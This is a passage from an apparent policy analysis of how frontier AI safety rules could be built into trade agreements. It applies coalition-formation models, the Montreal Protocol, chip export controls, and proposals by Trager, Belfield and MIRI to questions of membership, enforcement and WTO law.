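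A threat to abandon the treaty unless all ten states join is not credible. If one refused, the other nine would each still net 5.5 by going ahead, so they could agree to continue without it. A group of four can credibly threaten to abandon the treaty unless all four join, because if one refused, the other three would prefer to stop.

In general, the size of the stable group is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Treaties therefore attract the most members when cooperation would achieve the least. If the precaution cost 8.5, nine states would join, but full membership would bring each state only 1.5. If it cost 1.5, full membership would bring each state 8.5, but only two would join, because two are enough to make acting worthwhile and the rest can rely on them.

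Membership stays small even though Barrett assumes that members always keep their promises. The penalties in a trade agreement therefore don't solve the problem, because they apply only to states that have made the commitment. Penalties aimed at non-members can change the result, as Barrett notes of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

#### How far to trust the number

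Later models have often produced small groups too. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), a review of this literature, describes Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis's finding that, under cost and benefit formulas economists often use, a treaty attracts at most four countries, however many there are in the world. But Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus depends on particular formulas, and they find that large groups are possible under other assumptions about costs. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that a group can start small and grow when members cooperate only partially. For an AI treaty, the model's explanation of why states stay out is therefore more dependable than any exact limit on membership.

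That reason applies best to strict training rules, because non-members also benefit from the safety that members' compliance produces. The benefits of a deployment rule go mainly to the state that adopts it, and a state that gains more than it loses from a rule will adopt it whatever others do. Barrett makes this point about ozone-depleting chemicals, arguing that each industrial country had enough to gain from a ban that it would have adopted one alone.

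The EU and California adopted their frontier AI laws without waiting for other governments, which suggests they expected these fairly light duties to do them more good than harm. A treaty no stricter than those laws might attract many members but would change little in the places that already have them. Under the model, the difficulty arises with rules that no state would adopt alone, such as a cap on the size of training runs.

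### When states are unequal

Unlike ten equal states, real states have very different shares of AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 72% of the world's total and China about 10%.

The ten-state example can show how this affects incentives if the total cost stays at 35 and the total benefit to each state stays at 10, but both are divided in proportion to computing capacity. The largest state has 72% of the capacity, the second has 10%, and the other eight have 2.25% each. The largest state's precaution now costs it 25.2 and gives every state 7.2.

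Four equal states covered 40% of training, whereas a group of four that includes the two largest states covers 86.5%. But the largest state now bears most of the burden and gets the same benefit as every other state. Even if all ten joined, its benefit would be 10 and its burden 25.2, so it would refuse unless others made up the difference.

The other nine states could pay the largest state to take its precaution. It loses 18 by doing so alone, while each of the others gains 7.2. Three of them could cover the loss by paying 6 each, and each would still gain 1.2. Two could not, because their combined gain is only 14.4. So the deal again needs four states, the largest and three that pay, and the other six again have a reason to leave the paying to others.

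The compensation could be market access or a concession on another subject in the same agreement instead of money, which is an argument for a trade forum. The calculation also assumes that every state has the same amount to lose from an accident. A large, heavily computerised economy probably has more to lose, so the United States might ask for less than the calculation suggests.

### Which agreements contain the right states

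A rule on training needs to have as members the states where developers work. Chip suppliers also matter, because a frontier training run requires many advanced chips and only a few companies can make them. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of the chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, supply much of the specialised memory. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Tokyo Electron, in Japan, makes other essential equipment.

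| Agreement | Main developers and suppliers inside | Main ones outside |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI; Nvidia | China's developers; TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, ASML, Tokyo Electron |
| CPTPP | Google DeepMind's London headquarters, Canada's Cohere; Tokyo Electron | American and Chinese developers; Nvidia, TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, ASML |
| The EU and its trade partners | Mistral; ASML. Partners include Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea | American and Chinese developers; Nvidia, TSMC |
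| RCEP | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI; Huawei, SK Hynix, Samsung, Tokyo Electron | American developers; Nvidia, TSMC, ASML |
| ASEAN | No leading developer, but large data centres in Malaysia and Singapore | All the developers and suppliers named above |

None of these agreements includes both the United States and China, and none includes Taiwan. The EU's row also looks stronger than it is, because the EU has a separate treaty with each partner. A rule in its agreement with Japan would create no duty between Japan and South Korea.

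For a training rule, the USMCA has by far the best coverage, because its three members hold nearly three-quarters of the world's computing capacity. But a rule there would depend almost entirely on the United States. The CPTPP has twelve members, but a training rule there would cover few of the largest training runs. It could still stop members from becoming refuges for developers avoiding rules elsewhere. Chinese companies, for example, already rent computing capacity in Malaysia, which is a CPTPP member.

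The same table is more favourable for deployment rules. The CPTPP's members account for more than 15% of world GDP, according to the New Zealand Government's *New Zealand welcomes Costa Rica joining CPTPP* (2026), and the EU's single market is larger. Few developers would want to lose either market, so a deployment rule can work even if no state that trains frontier models joins.

The USMCA and RCEP could also add identical chapters on training, which would give the United States and China the same duty. But neither could bring a case against the other, because they would owe the duty to different partners. Splitting a treaty in two doesn't prevent free riding either. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that when there are many countries, Barrett's result holds for two agreements as well as for one.

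### Start small and strict, or broad and loose?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in the 1990s that a treaty should start with a few committed states. As a warning, they cited a plan to protect the Mediterranean. Its negotiators got every government to agree by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then increased.

The model ranks states from most to least willing. Members vote on one policy for everybody, so the policy is the one the middle member prefers. If eleven states join, they adopt the policy that the sixth most willing state wants. If only the five most willing join, they adopt the third state's choice, which is much stricter. The founders can then admit other states as those states become more willing.

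Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objects that this result depends on giving all members the same policy. Many treaties set different duties for different members, as the Kyoto Protocol did with emissions targets for industrial countries. A reluctant state can then join on easier terms without the willing states having to relax their own.

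Gilligan's numerical example has five states. Without a treaty, four would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the four willing states cuts the total to about 3.5. If the fifth joins too, it reduces its own emissions by only a third, but the total falls to about 2.2 because the other four make deeper cuts in return for its reduction.

This is compatible with Barrett's argument. In the same example, the fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, where it would still benefit from the others' cuts. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that a treaty fails if any invited state rejects it, which he acknowledges is a limitation. Giving members different duties can therefore stop a reluctant member from weakening everyone's obligations, but it doesn't give that state a reason to join.

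A frontier AI treaty could easily give its members different kinds of duty. States with frontier developers could require assessments of large training runs, states with data centres that rent out computing power could make the owners identify their largest customers, and chip-making states could report exports. Setting different levels of the same duty would be riskier. If one member required assessments from 10^25 operations and another from 10^27, developers could move their runs to the second member to avoid assessment while staying within the treaty. Such differences matter less for deployment rules, because each member tests what enters its own market, unless the treaty obliges members to accept one another's test results. In that case, a developer could enter every market by passing the weakest test.

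#### What happened in 211 environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the supposed trade-off on 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They noted each text's features and compared them with the number of ratifications by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. They allowed for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

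| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring provisions | No significant difference |
| Enforcement provisions | No significant difference |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |
| Assistance open to all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |

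The usual view is only partly right. Governments avoided precise targets, and a computation threshold is one. But they did not avoid monitoring or enforcement, and they favoured treaties with a dispute procedure, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants AI rules in a trade agreement.

Bernauer and colleagues concede that the enforcement clauses may have been too weak to deter countries from joining. They recorded only whether a clause existed, so one that allows tariffs on a member's cars counted the same as one that allows a committee to express concern. The sample also leaves out talks that never produced a treaty, some of which may have failed because a participant insisted on strong enforcement. The very large figure for assistance should also be read with caution. Negotiators who want every developing country to join are likely both to offer assistance and to campaign for ratification,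 and the data cannot easily separate the effects of the two.

The study also counts countries without weighting them by how much of the problem they cause. Assistance would probably bring many states into an AI treaty, and Scholefield and colleagues review proposals to attract members by sharing AI resources and technology. Most of the states that joined for this reason would not train frontier models, but their membership would leave developers fewer places to go to avoid a rule on training.

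Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that a large group makes a first trade agreement shallower because its members want different things, but that this effect should not appear in follow-up agreements. If they are right, a group that already shares a trade agreement might add a strict AI chapter more easily than the same number of states starting without one.

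### Waiting until enough states have joined

A minimum participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states, or states of enough weight, have ratified it. A government can then ratify early without the risk of being bound almost alone. In the ten-state example, a clause requiring four ratifications would mean that the first three states to ratify are not bound until a fourth joins them.

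The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications to take effect, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controls. Gilligan reports that it took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of consumption. Most treaties also exceed the minimum participation they require. Barrett infers that a minimum participation clause usually helps willing states move together and does less to stop others from free riding.

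Setting the minimum too high gives particular states a veto. Unless all twelve signatories ratified the original Trans-Pacific Partnership within two years, it needed ratification by at least six that together had 85% of the group's GDP. The United States had about 60%, so the agreement could not take effect after it withdrew. The remaining eleven dropped the GDP condition when they wrote the CPTPP, which took effect in December 2018 after six ratifications.

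A high minimum also lets a late ratifier demand concessions. To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by industrial countries that produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed to terms for Russia's entry to the WTO.

For a training rule, drafters could measure each state's weight by its computing capacity. On Epoch AI's estimates, any minimum above 28% would require the United States, and any minimum above 90% would require China as well. With a minimum of 60%, other states would have no obligations until the United States joined. This would spare them from making sacrifices that achieved nothing, but the rule might never take effect. A minimum of 15% would let the rule start without either country, but most frontier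 training would then be outside it. Because capacity is growing so fast, the clause would also need to specify which year's figures count.

A deployment rule hardly needs such a clause, although developers would pay more attention if several large markets acted together.

### Adding members later

An accession clause lets states join a treaty after it is in force. One allowed the Budapest Convention on cybercrime to grow from a European treaty into one with 84 parties. Regional trade agreements often have such clauses, but their members tend to use them slowly. NAFTA, the USMCA's predecessor, had one for 26 years and never gained a member, although its governments invited Chile to negotiate in 1994. The USMCA has no accession clause, so another country could join only if the three members amended the agreement.

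The European Union is the main exception. It began with six states, now has 27, and took on much deeper common rules as it grew. But its newer members wanted subsidies, a political home and access to a huge market, and few other agreements can offer as much.

#### The CPTPP

The CPTPP's founders meant it to expand. An applicant needs the members' consent to open talks. It then shows that its laws meet the CPTPP's standards, negotiates access to its market with every member, and waits for unanimous approval before signing and ratifying.

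Only Britain has completed the accession process in almost eight years. It applied in February 2021 and became the twelfth member on 15 December 2024. Costa Rica was to be the thirteenth. It had agreed to open 19 regulated professions and to accept its first international obligations on state-owned enterprises (British Department for Business & Trade, *Costa Rica to join UK as member of £13 trillion global trade*). The members approved its accession in May 2026, and it was due to sign in November. On 28 October its president shelved the plan (La Nación, *Mientras Costa Rica frenó su ingreso, ocho países avanzan para unirse*). The government then told the twelve members that it would not sign (La Nación, *Esta es la carta con la que Costa Rica comunicó decisión*).

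Radio New Zealand's *Costa Rica becomes 13th member of CPTPP* (2026) lists nine other applicants: China, Taiwan, Ecuador, Uruguay, Ukraine, Indonesia, the Philippines, the United Arab Emirates and Cambodia. Uruguay is already negotiating. In late November the members agreed to open talks with the Emirates, Indonesia and the Philippines, according to Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026).

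China and Taiwan both applied in September 2021 and are still waiting. Of all the applicants, they would add the most to a training rule, because China has the largest group of frontier developers outside the United States and Taiwan makes most of the chips. Any member can block either of them, and admitting one before the other would be a serious diplomatic act.

#### The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement

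DEPA, the digital agreement founded by Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, should be easier to join because it has no tariff commitments to negotiate. It took effect in January 2021, and South Korea became the first new member in May 2024. China applied in November 2021. Its talks began in earnest in August 2022, when the members set up a working group, and were still going on in mid-2025. Canada applied in May 2022 and also went through a working group.

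Even a small agreement can gain a useful member. South Korea, which is home to two of the world's most important memory-chip makers, joined the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA). But DEPA is easy to join partly because it requires little of its members. Its article on AI promotes ethical frameworks and cooperation, and the agreement provides no tariff benefits that members could withhold from one another.

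Countries apply to join the CPTPP because its members keep the trade benefits largely to themselves. The safety produced by a training rule reaches everyone, so outsiders have less reason to join once the founders have begun to apply it. The CPTPP's queue of applicants therefore does not mean that states would also seek to join a training rule. An accession clause would bring in more countries only if membership also offered something that outsiders could not get.

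Adding the rule to an existing trade agreement is one way to give countries a reason to accept it. An applicant normally has to accept the whole text, so a future member of the CPTPP would have to accept an AI chapter to get the tariff cuts. In November 2026, the CPTPP's members launched talks on upgrading the agreement and opened it to three more countries. If they want a binding AI chapter, it would be easier to agree on one among twelve governments than among fifteen, because each new member gains a say over later changes.

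## Trade measures against non-members

A non-party trade measure restricts trade with states outside a treaty, to protect the treaty's rules or to press those states to join. Environmental treaties often include such measures. According to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), these restrictions usually exempt non-members that meet the treaty's requirements.

Trade measures against non-members are aimed at the free-riding problem in the ten-state example. Each state that took the precaution bore a cost of 3.5 and gave every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A fifth state would have lost a net 2.5 by joining, so only four took part.

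### When a penalty makes joining worthwhile

Suppose each member also restricts trade with non-members, and each non-member loses 0.6 from each member's restrictions. With four members, a non-member loses 2.4, slightly less than the 2.5 it would lose by joining. With five, it loses 3, so it does better by joining.

| Other states already inside | A state that joins gets | A state that stays out gets |
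|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 3.6 |

Without a further provision, the treaty would still have only four members. A minimum participation clause prevents this by bringing the treaty into force only once six states have ratified it. Every state outside then gains by joining, so all ten join and the trade restrictions no longer apply to anyone.

This ignores the losses to members, since a country that bans an import has to do without it or pay more for a substitute. If a member loses 0.6 for each non-member it restricts, the same amount the non-member loses, a state gains by joining only when seven others already belong, so the threshold has to rise to eight.

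Each member loses 0.6 by enforcing the restrictions, so it also has a reason to leave enforcement to the others. Suppose nine states have joined and a tenth refuses. The tenth will join if at least five members enforce the restrictions, because it loses 3 when five do. But if five members leave enforcement to the others, only four still enforce, and the tenth state is better off outside.

Penalties are also weakest against the state whose membership matters most. If costs and benefits are divided by real shares of computing capacity, the largest state loses 18 by taking the precaution. To outweigh that loss, the other nine would each have to impose restrictions that make it lose more than 2, over three times the original 0.6. The eight smallest states lose only about 0.56 each by joining, so restrictions by a single member would be enough to get each of them to join.

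Trade measures matter more for training rules than for deployment rules, because they let members use their markets, or their control of chips, to influence what happens in another country's data centres.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is the best-known treaty with trade measures against non-members. Its *Article 4*, as published by UNEP, covers four kinds of trade with non-parties, each with a rough equivalent in AI.

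| Trade with non-parties | What the parties did | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| The main chemicals (CFCs and halons) | Banned imports from 1990 and exports from 1993 | Access to a model |
| Products containing them, such as refrigerators | Banned imports of products on a list that took effect in 1992 | Software or devices with a model built in |
| Products made with them but not containing them, such as some electronics | Decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible | Goods designed with a model's help |
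| Technology for making or using them | Promised to discourage exports | AI chips and the machines that make them |

The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* reports that the treaty had 163 parties by 1997 and was universally ratified in 2009. It credits the treaty's club-like mix of benefits and trade terms, but researchers disagree about how much of the growth in membership the trade bans explain.

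South Korea is the strongest evidence for the bans. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that Korean factories made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the country used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, so Korea could probably have become self-sufficient. Korea also expected phasing them out to cost far more than it would receive in aid. But its electronics industry exported $13.5 billion of goods in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets. Korea joined in 1992.

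A year later the parties dropped the threat. Manufacturers used CFCs to clean electronic parts, and the treaty's technical panel found that this left no trace an inspector could detect. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, the parties agreed that a ban on goods made with the chemicals was not feasible. Korea may therefore have joined partly because of a restriction that nobody could have enforced.

The bans did less to persuade other developing countries. Apart from Mexico, very few joined before the parties met in London in 1990, although the treaty had provided for trade bans since 1987. India and China said they would join only if they received enough money. In London the parties agreed on a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for 1991–93 and another $80 million if India and China joined. Membership then grew quickly. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the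 effects of the bans from those of the fund. It suggests that India and China joined because of the money, and that hardly any country could then do without trade with the members.

Sandler and Murdoch are more sceptical in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*. They find that the cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s are what one would expect if each country had followed its own interests, which suggests that the early members would have made most of those cuts anyway. National income and two measures of countries' preferences explain most of the differences between countries' cuts.

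These findings are compatible because they concern different countries at different times. Sandler and Murdoch explain the first cuts, which rich countries mostly made, while the argument for the bans is based on states that joined later. The bans probably did most to stop exporters such as Korea from expanding production while others cut it.

Frontier AI lacks an important condition for that success. The United States, France, Germany and Japan, all major producers of the chemicals, were early members, so countries with the largest markets put pressure on those with smaller ones. Under an AI treaty without the United States, countries with smaller markets would have to put pressure on a country with a larger one.

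Under Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, the parties can allow normal trade with a non-party that they find in full compliance with the protocol's controls. If an AI treaty had the same exemption and Congress passed a training rule equivalent to the treaty's, the United States could keep its trade without accepting an international body's authority, which is what it most objects to.

### Nordhaus's climate club

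The economist William Nordhaus estimated in a 2015 article how large a trade penalty a climate treaty would need. The model divides the world into 15 regions. Each region can join a club whose members charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions, or stay out and face a uniform percentage tariff on all its exports to members. Nordhaus tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%.

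No significant club survived without a tariff. With a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all the regions, and at $50, fairly low tariffs still kept participation high. At $100, even a 10% tariff left many regions outside. For AI, this suggests that a modest penalty might be enough to get states to accept a duty to assess training runs, but probably not a halt to frontier training, which would require the leading states to give up far more.

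The tariff in Nordhaus's climate club applies to all goods from non-members, regardless of the emissions from making them. Nordhaus thought that measuring the carbon in each product would be complicated. He also thought that a tariff on that carbon would put too little pressure on non-members, since much of the carbon comes from activities such as power generation, whose output countries rarely trade. AI training also takes place at home, and much of its value never crosses a border as a good, so an AI club might do better with a general tariff than with one on AI products.

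The result depends on two favourable assumptions. In the model, a small tariff benefits the countries that impose it, because foreign exporters lower their prices to keep customers. Members therefore have no reason to stop enforcing it, unlike those in the ten-state example. Nordhaus also assumed that non-members would not retaliate, and proposed changing international law to forbid retaliation. That assumption has looked less realistic since 2025, when the United States put tariffs of at least 10% on goods from most of its trading partners. An extra 3% might hardly matter to a government already in a trade war, or it might provoke another round of tariffs.

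### Four proposals for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes restricting trade with countries that fail to regulate AI to an agreed standard. Belfield would deny such countries advanced chips under a "Secure Chips Agreement". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) drafted a full treaty that the United States and China would lead, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A fourth plan would start with only middle powers, which here means states other than those two.

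| Proposal | Founding members | What triggers the restriction | What members restrict | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Any willing group of states | A country has no certificate from a new international AI organisation | Imports of goods made with AI from that country, and possibly exports of chips to it | Free trade in AI products, and help with monitoring companies |
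| Belfield | The United States and allies that supply chips or chipmaking equipment | An international AI agency has not found the country compliant | Exports of large quantities of the most advanced AI chips | A continuing supply of those chips |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | A country has not joined | Exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, with sanctions if it pursues superintelligence | Chips and supervised use of existing AI |
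| Middle-power plan | States with at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | A country stays out, with heavier penalties if it crosses set limits on AI research | Exports of AI hardware and software and imports of AI services, rising to complete economic isolation | Trade with the other members, who share the cost of any retaliation |

#### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues borrow their method from aviation. The US aviation regulator can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country fails to meet international safety standards. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the same standards.

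The AI organisation would certify countries, and national regulators would license companies. In one version, a developer would need a licence to build a model using more than 10^24 operations, and would have to describe its data, hardware and training procedure in advance. The scheme would therefore use import bans, which apply when someone sells a product, to enforce a rule about training in another country.

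*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a weak and a strong form of trade restrictions on uncertified countries. In the weak form, each member chooses whether to impose them. In the strong form, a country must write them into its own law before it can be certified. Neither form needs a treaty, since governments can coordinate their domestic laws without one.

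#### Withholding chips

Belfield models the chip agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty allows exports of nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards, and the chip agreement would do the same for the hardware used in frontier training. Only five governments would have to take an active part: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

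Members would begin with a register of advanced chips, which could work with reports from as few as six companies. Supplier audits and on-chip security features would follow. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the system only after these steps. The restriction would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, and a country that later met the safeguards could buy them again.

#### MIRI's draft treaty

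Scher and colleagues want a halt rather than an assessment, so their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Members would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse them to everyone else. They would not approve sales of chipmaking equipment by default, even to other members, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

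MIRI's separate account of how to deal with non-members includes import bans on their AI services. The draft agreement's articles on chip sales and sanctions do not list such a ban, although "trade restrictions" in the sanctions article could include one. The draft also permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to adopt the draft.

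#### Starting without the superpowers

The middle-power plan takes effect when its members account for 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The population threshold is harder for rich countries to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea together have well over 20% of the world's GDP but only about 9% of its people. The EU and India could meet both thresholds by themselves. Without India, the group would need several of the largest developing countries, whose governments have so far shown more interest in getting access to AI than in restricting it.

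Under the plan, each new member is supposed to make staying out more expensive, until the United States or China joins to avoid isolation. Members would agree in advance which research triggers which penalty and would impose it together. This is meant to stop members from leaving enforcement to others.

### Can customs officers find the AI in a product?

The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose resembles the ban on goods made with CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol's parties abandoned. CFCs left traces in some products, which a laboratory could find at great expense. A model's advice leaves no trace in a product, so a chair designed with a banned model is indistinguishable from any other chair.

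Customs officers could ask importers for a signed declaration and have auditors check a manufacturer's software contracts. These checks might work for a large carmaker, but they would miss an engineer who used a chatbot on a private account. Developers can also hide a model's origins through distillation.

A broad ban would cause even more trouble if the United States had no certificate. Offices in almost every country use American AI models, so a Japanese car designed with one would have an uncertified supply chain. Japan and Germany would have to block each other's exports as well as American ones.

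Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, and say that governments would have to keep developing their export control systems. They also refer to "relevant AI products", which leaves room for a much narrower ban. If the ban covered only AI services and products with a built-in model, officials could identify most of what it covered. The parties to the Montreal Protocol also managed to ban both the chemicals and the products that contained them. Nordhaus's general tariff would avoid the problem of identifying AI products, because officials would only need to know a product's country of origin.

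### Can members do without foreign AI services?

A member can stop most companies from using a banned AI service, though not every private user. The bigger problem is that the ban may hurt the member more than the developer.

In *Import imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers need frontier AI and should secure it through several import deals, supported by less advanced models of their own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI exposes these countries to decisions made elsewhere, but advises against cutting off valuable partnerships. Schwab and colleagues, by contrast, point out that middle powers' markets give them influence over what developers must demonstrate. These arguments can both hold, because a large market gives a government leverage only if developers believe the government would close it.

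Developers would find the threat of an import ban more believable if it applied to one company at a time. If Canada excluded only a developer that refused to assess its models, Canadian customers could switch to another American company that had complied. A ban triggered by the US government's refusal to join a treaty would exclude OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, however carefully each worked, and Canadian companies would lose most of the best models at once. All four proposals judge countries by their governments' conduct. This makes sense for chip exports, but it would make an import ban on American services very damaging to the country imposing it.

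Members could also deny non-members access to their AI services, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible further step. This is easier to enforce than an import ban because the provider controls the accounts, and OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve customers in China. But it is of little use to a group with no frontier developer.

### How long do chip controls last?

In 2024, Belfield answered the main objections to a chip agreement. Smuggling existed, but most assessments considered it small-scale. China was years, if not decades, away from making comparable chips. Stockpiles would not help for long, because new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

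The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, with mixed results. Epoch AI estimates that China has about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, which suggests that the controls have limited how many chips it has. But they have not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed models.

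A fixed stock of chips also becomes more useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a non-member cut off from new chips could, after four years, train a model that would have needed 81 times as much computation at the start. Some of this gain would be lost as chips wear out. Scher and colleagues would also ban much of the research that reduces the computation needed, but a non-member could continue it.

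MIRI would deal with Chinese chips by making China a founding member, which would put its factories under the same controls as everyone else's. That is a better answer than Belfield's if China agrees. Belfield thinks a group of US allies without China is more likely, and argues that the agreement would treat China more generously than current policy does, because it would offer China a way to regain access to chips.

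American policy is another weak point. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is much more powerful than the H20, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A government that is willing to trade chip controls for money or concessions may not keep them in place to support a safety rule.

### Would members punish a large ally?

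In June 2025, Canada was about to collect a tax on large digital companies, most of them American. President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada withdrew it two days later. The case concerned revenue rather than safety, but it shows that a close ally of the United States may drop a rule for American technology companies when keeping it would put the ally's exports at risk.

China can resist in a similar way. In 2025 it answered American trade restrictions with controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for many high-technology products. Each side found that it could seriously harm the other, and at the end of October they agreed to a truce. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* describes the truce as a tentative pause in the escalation of tariffs and of export and supply-chain restrictions.

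Trager and colleagues reply that governments should not have to decide on each punishment. In the strong form of their scheme, the restrictions are already in every member's law, so they apply unless governments act to stop them. This would help against a small country, since few politicians would bother to change the law for its sake. They would change it for the United States, because a legislature can repeal its own law in a week if the alternative is a tariff on its car industry. Trager and colleagues accept that if one key state left, others could follow, which might reduce the scheme to its weak form or end it.

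The middle-power plan depends most on its members standing up to a large state. A critic pointed out that the United States could press members one at a time, offering each a reason to leave. The drafters agreed, and said they had not had time to address this in their first version. They suggested very heavy penalties for defecting members, but thought the coalition would ultimately hold only if its leaders believed that superintelligence threatened their countries' survival. They also agreed that a superpower that expected to build superintelligence within a few years might accept enormous economic losses in the meantime.

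Chip controls against the United States are even less likely, because Nvidia is American and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence. Belfield's agreement could stop the Gulf states or Malaysia from becoming a refuge for developers avoiding a training rule, if the United States has adopted that rule itself.

### Clauses already aimed at third countries

Some trade agreements already penalise a partner for its dealings with an outsider. Article 32.10 of the USMCA requires a member to give the others three months' notice before starting free trade talks with a "non-market country" such as China, and to show them the text at least 30 days before signing. If the new agreement takes effect, the other two can end the USMCA with that member on six months' notice and continue it between themselves.

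The USMCA clause remains in force, and no member has used it to expel another. It adds little legal power, because any member can leave the agreement for any reason on six months' notice. Its main effect is to warn governments in advance. In January 2026, after Canada and China agreed to lower some tariffs, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods. Prime Minister Mark Carney replied that Canada was not seeking a free trade agreement with China and respected its USMCA commitments.

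A treaty on AI safety would not trigger Article 32.10, which covers only free trade agreements. But China has applied to join the CPTPP, to which Canada and Mexico belong. If they let China in, the United States could argue that they had entered a free trade agreement with a non-market country. The clause therefore gives Canada and Mexico a reason to keep China out of one of the few trade agreements that might one day bind Chinese developers to a training rule.

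Newer American agreements go further. In late October 2025 the United States concluded economic deals with Japan, South Korea, Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, as Kashdan, Kimura and Evans (2025), in *White House Announces Multiple Trade Deals*, report. The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with Malaysia contains several clauses on third countries:

- If the United States restricts imports of a good or service from a third country for economic or national security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure with an equivalent effect or agree on a timetable, to address a shared concern.
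- Malaysia must align with American export controls on sensitive technology and prevent its companies from undermining them.
- Malaysia must consult the United States before it signs a digital trade agreement that jeopardises essential American interests.
- If Malaysia signs a new trade agreement with a country that jeopardises those interests, and consultations fail, the United States can end the deal and restore its earlier tariff.

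The first two clauses together come close to the trade measures that Belfield and MIRI want, except that one government decides when they apply. If the United States adopted a training rule and barred AI services from countries without one, it could ask Malaysia to do the same. The third clause could hinder a rule that the United States opposed, since Malaysia would have to consult Washington before joining a digital agreement containing it.

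These clauses are legally weaker than their wording suggests. The agreement with Malaysia takes effect only after both governments confirm that they have completed their domestic procedures, not on signature. The threatened tariff has also lost its original legal basis, because the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the 1977 emergency powers law Trump had used to impose it does not authorise tariffs. The administration turned to other tariff laws, which either limit how long tariffs can last or require an investigation first. A partner that had promised to follow American restrictions in return for a lower tariff could reasonably ask what it still gets in exchange.

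## Legal limits and enforcement in trade agreements

Nearly every country that would impose or face trade restrictions under the coalition proposals belongs to the WTO. Members of an AI treaty would therefore have legal duties under WTO rules to the non-members they wanted to pressure. They would also need a way to enforce the rule among themselves, and trade agreements already have dispute panels and penalties for that purpose.

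### A ban on AI services under WTO law

If Japan joined a treaty with a rule on AI training and then banned AI services from every country without an equivalent rule, American developers would lose their Japanese customers, and the United States would complain to the WTO.

The WTO's General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and its General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. In *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, Sekine treats AI inside a physical product, such as a self-driving car, as part of a good, and AI that supplies information on its own as a service. Some products fit both descriptions, because a driver can get the same navigation software as a phone app or in an imported device. But a chatbot that runs on servers in Texas is fairly clearly a service, so GATS would govern most of Japan's ban.

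Like TRIPS, GATS has a most-favoured-nation rule against favouring one country's suppliers over another's. If Britain had a training rule and the United States did not, Japan's ban would exclude an American chatbot but admit a British one that did the same job. Japan would be treating them differently because of their countries' laws, not because of any difference between the chatbots, so the ban would very likely break the most-favoured-nation rule.

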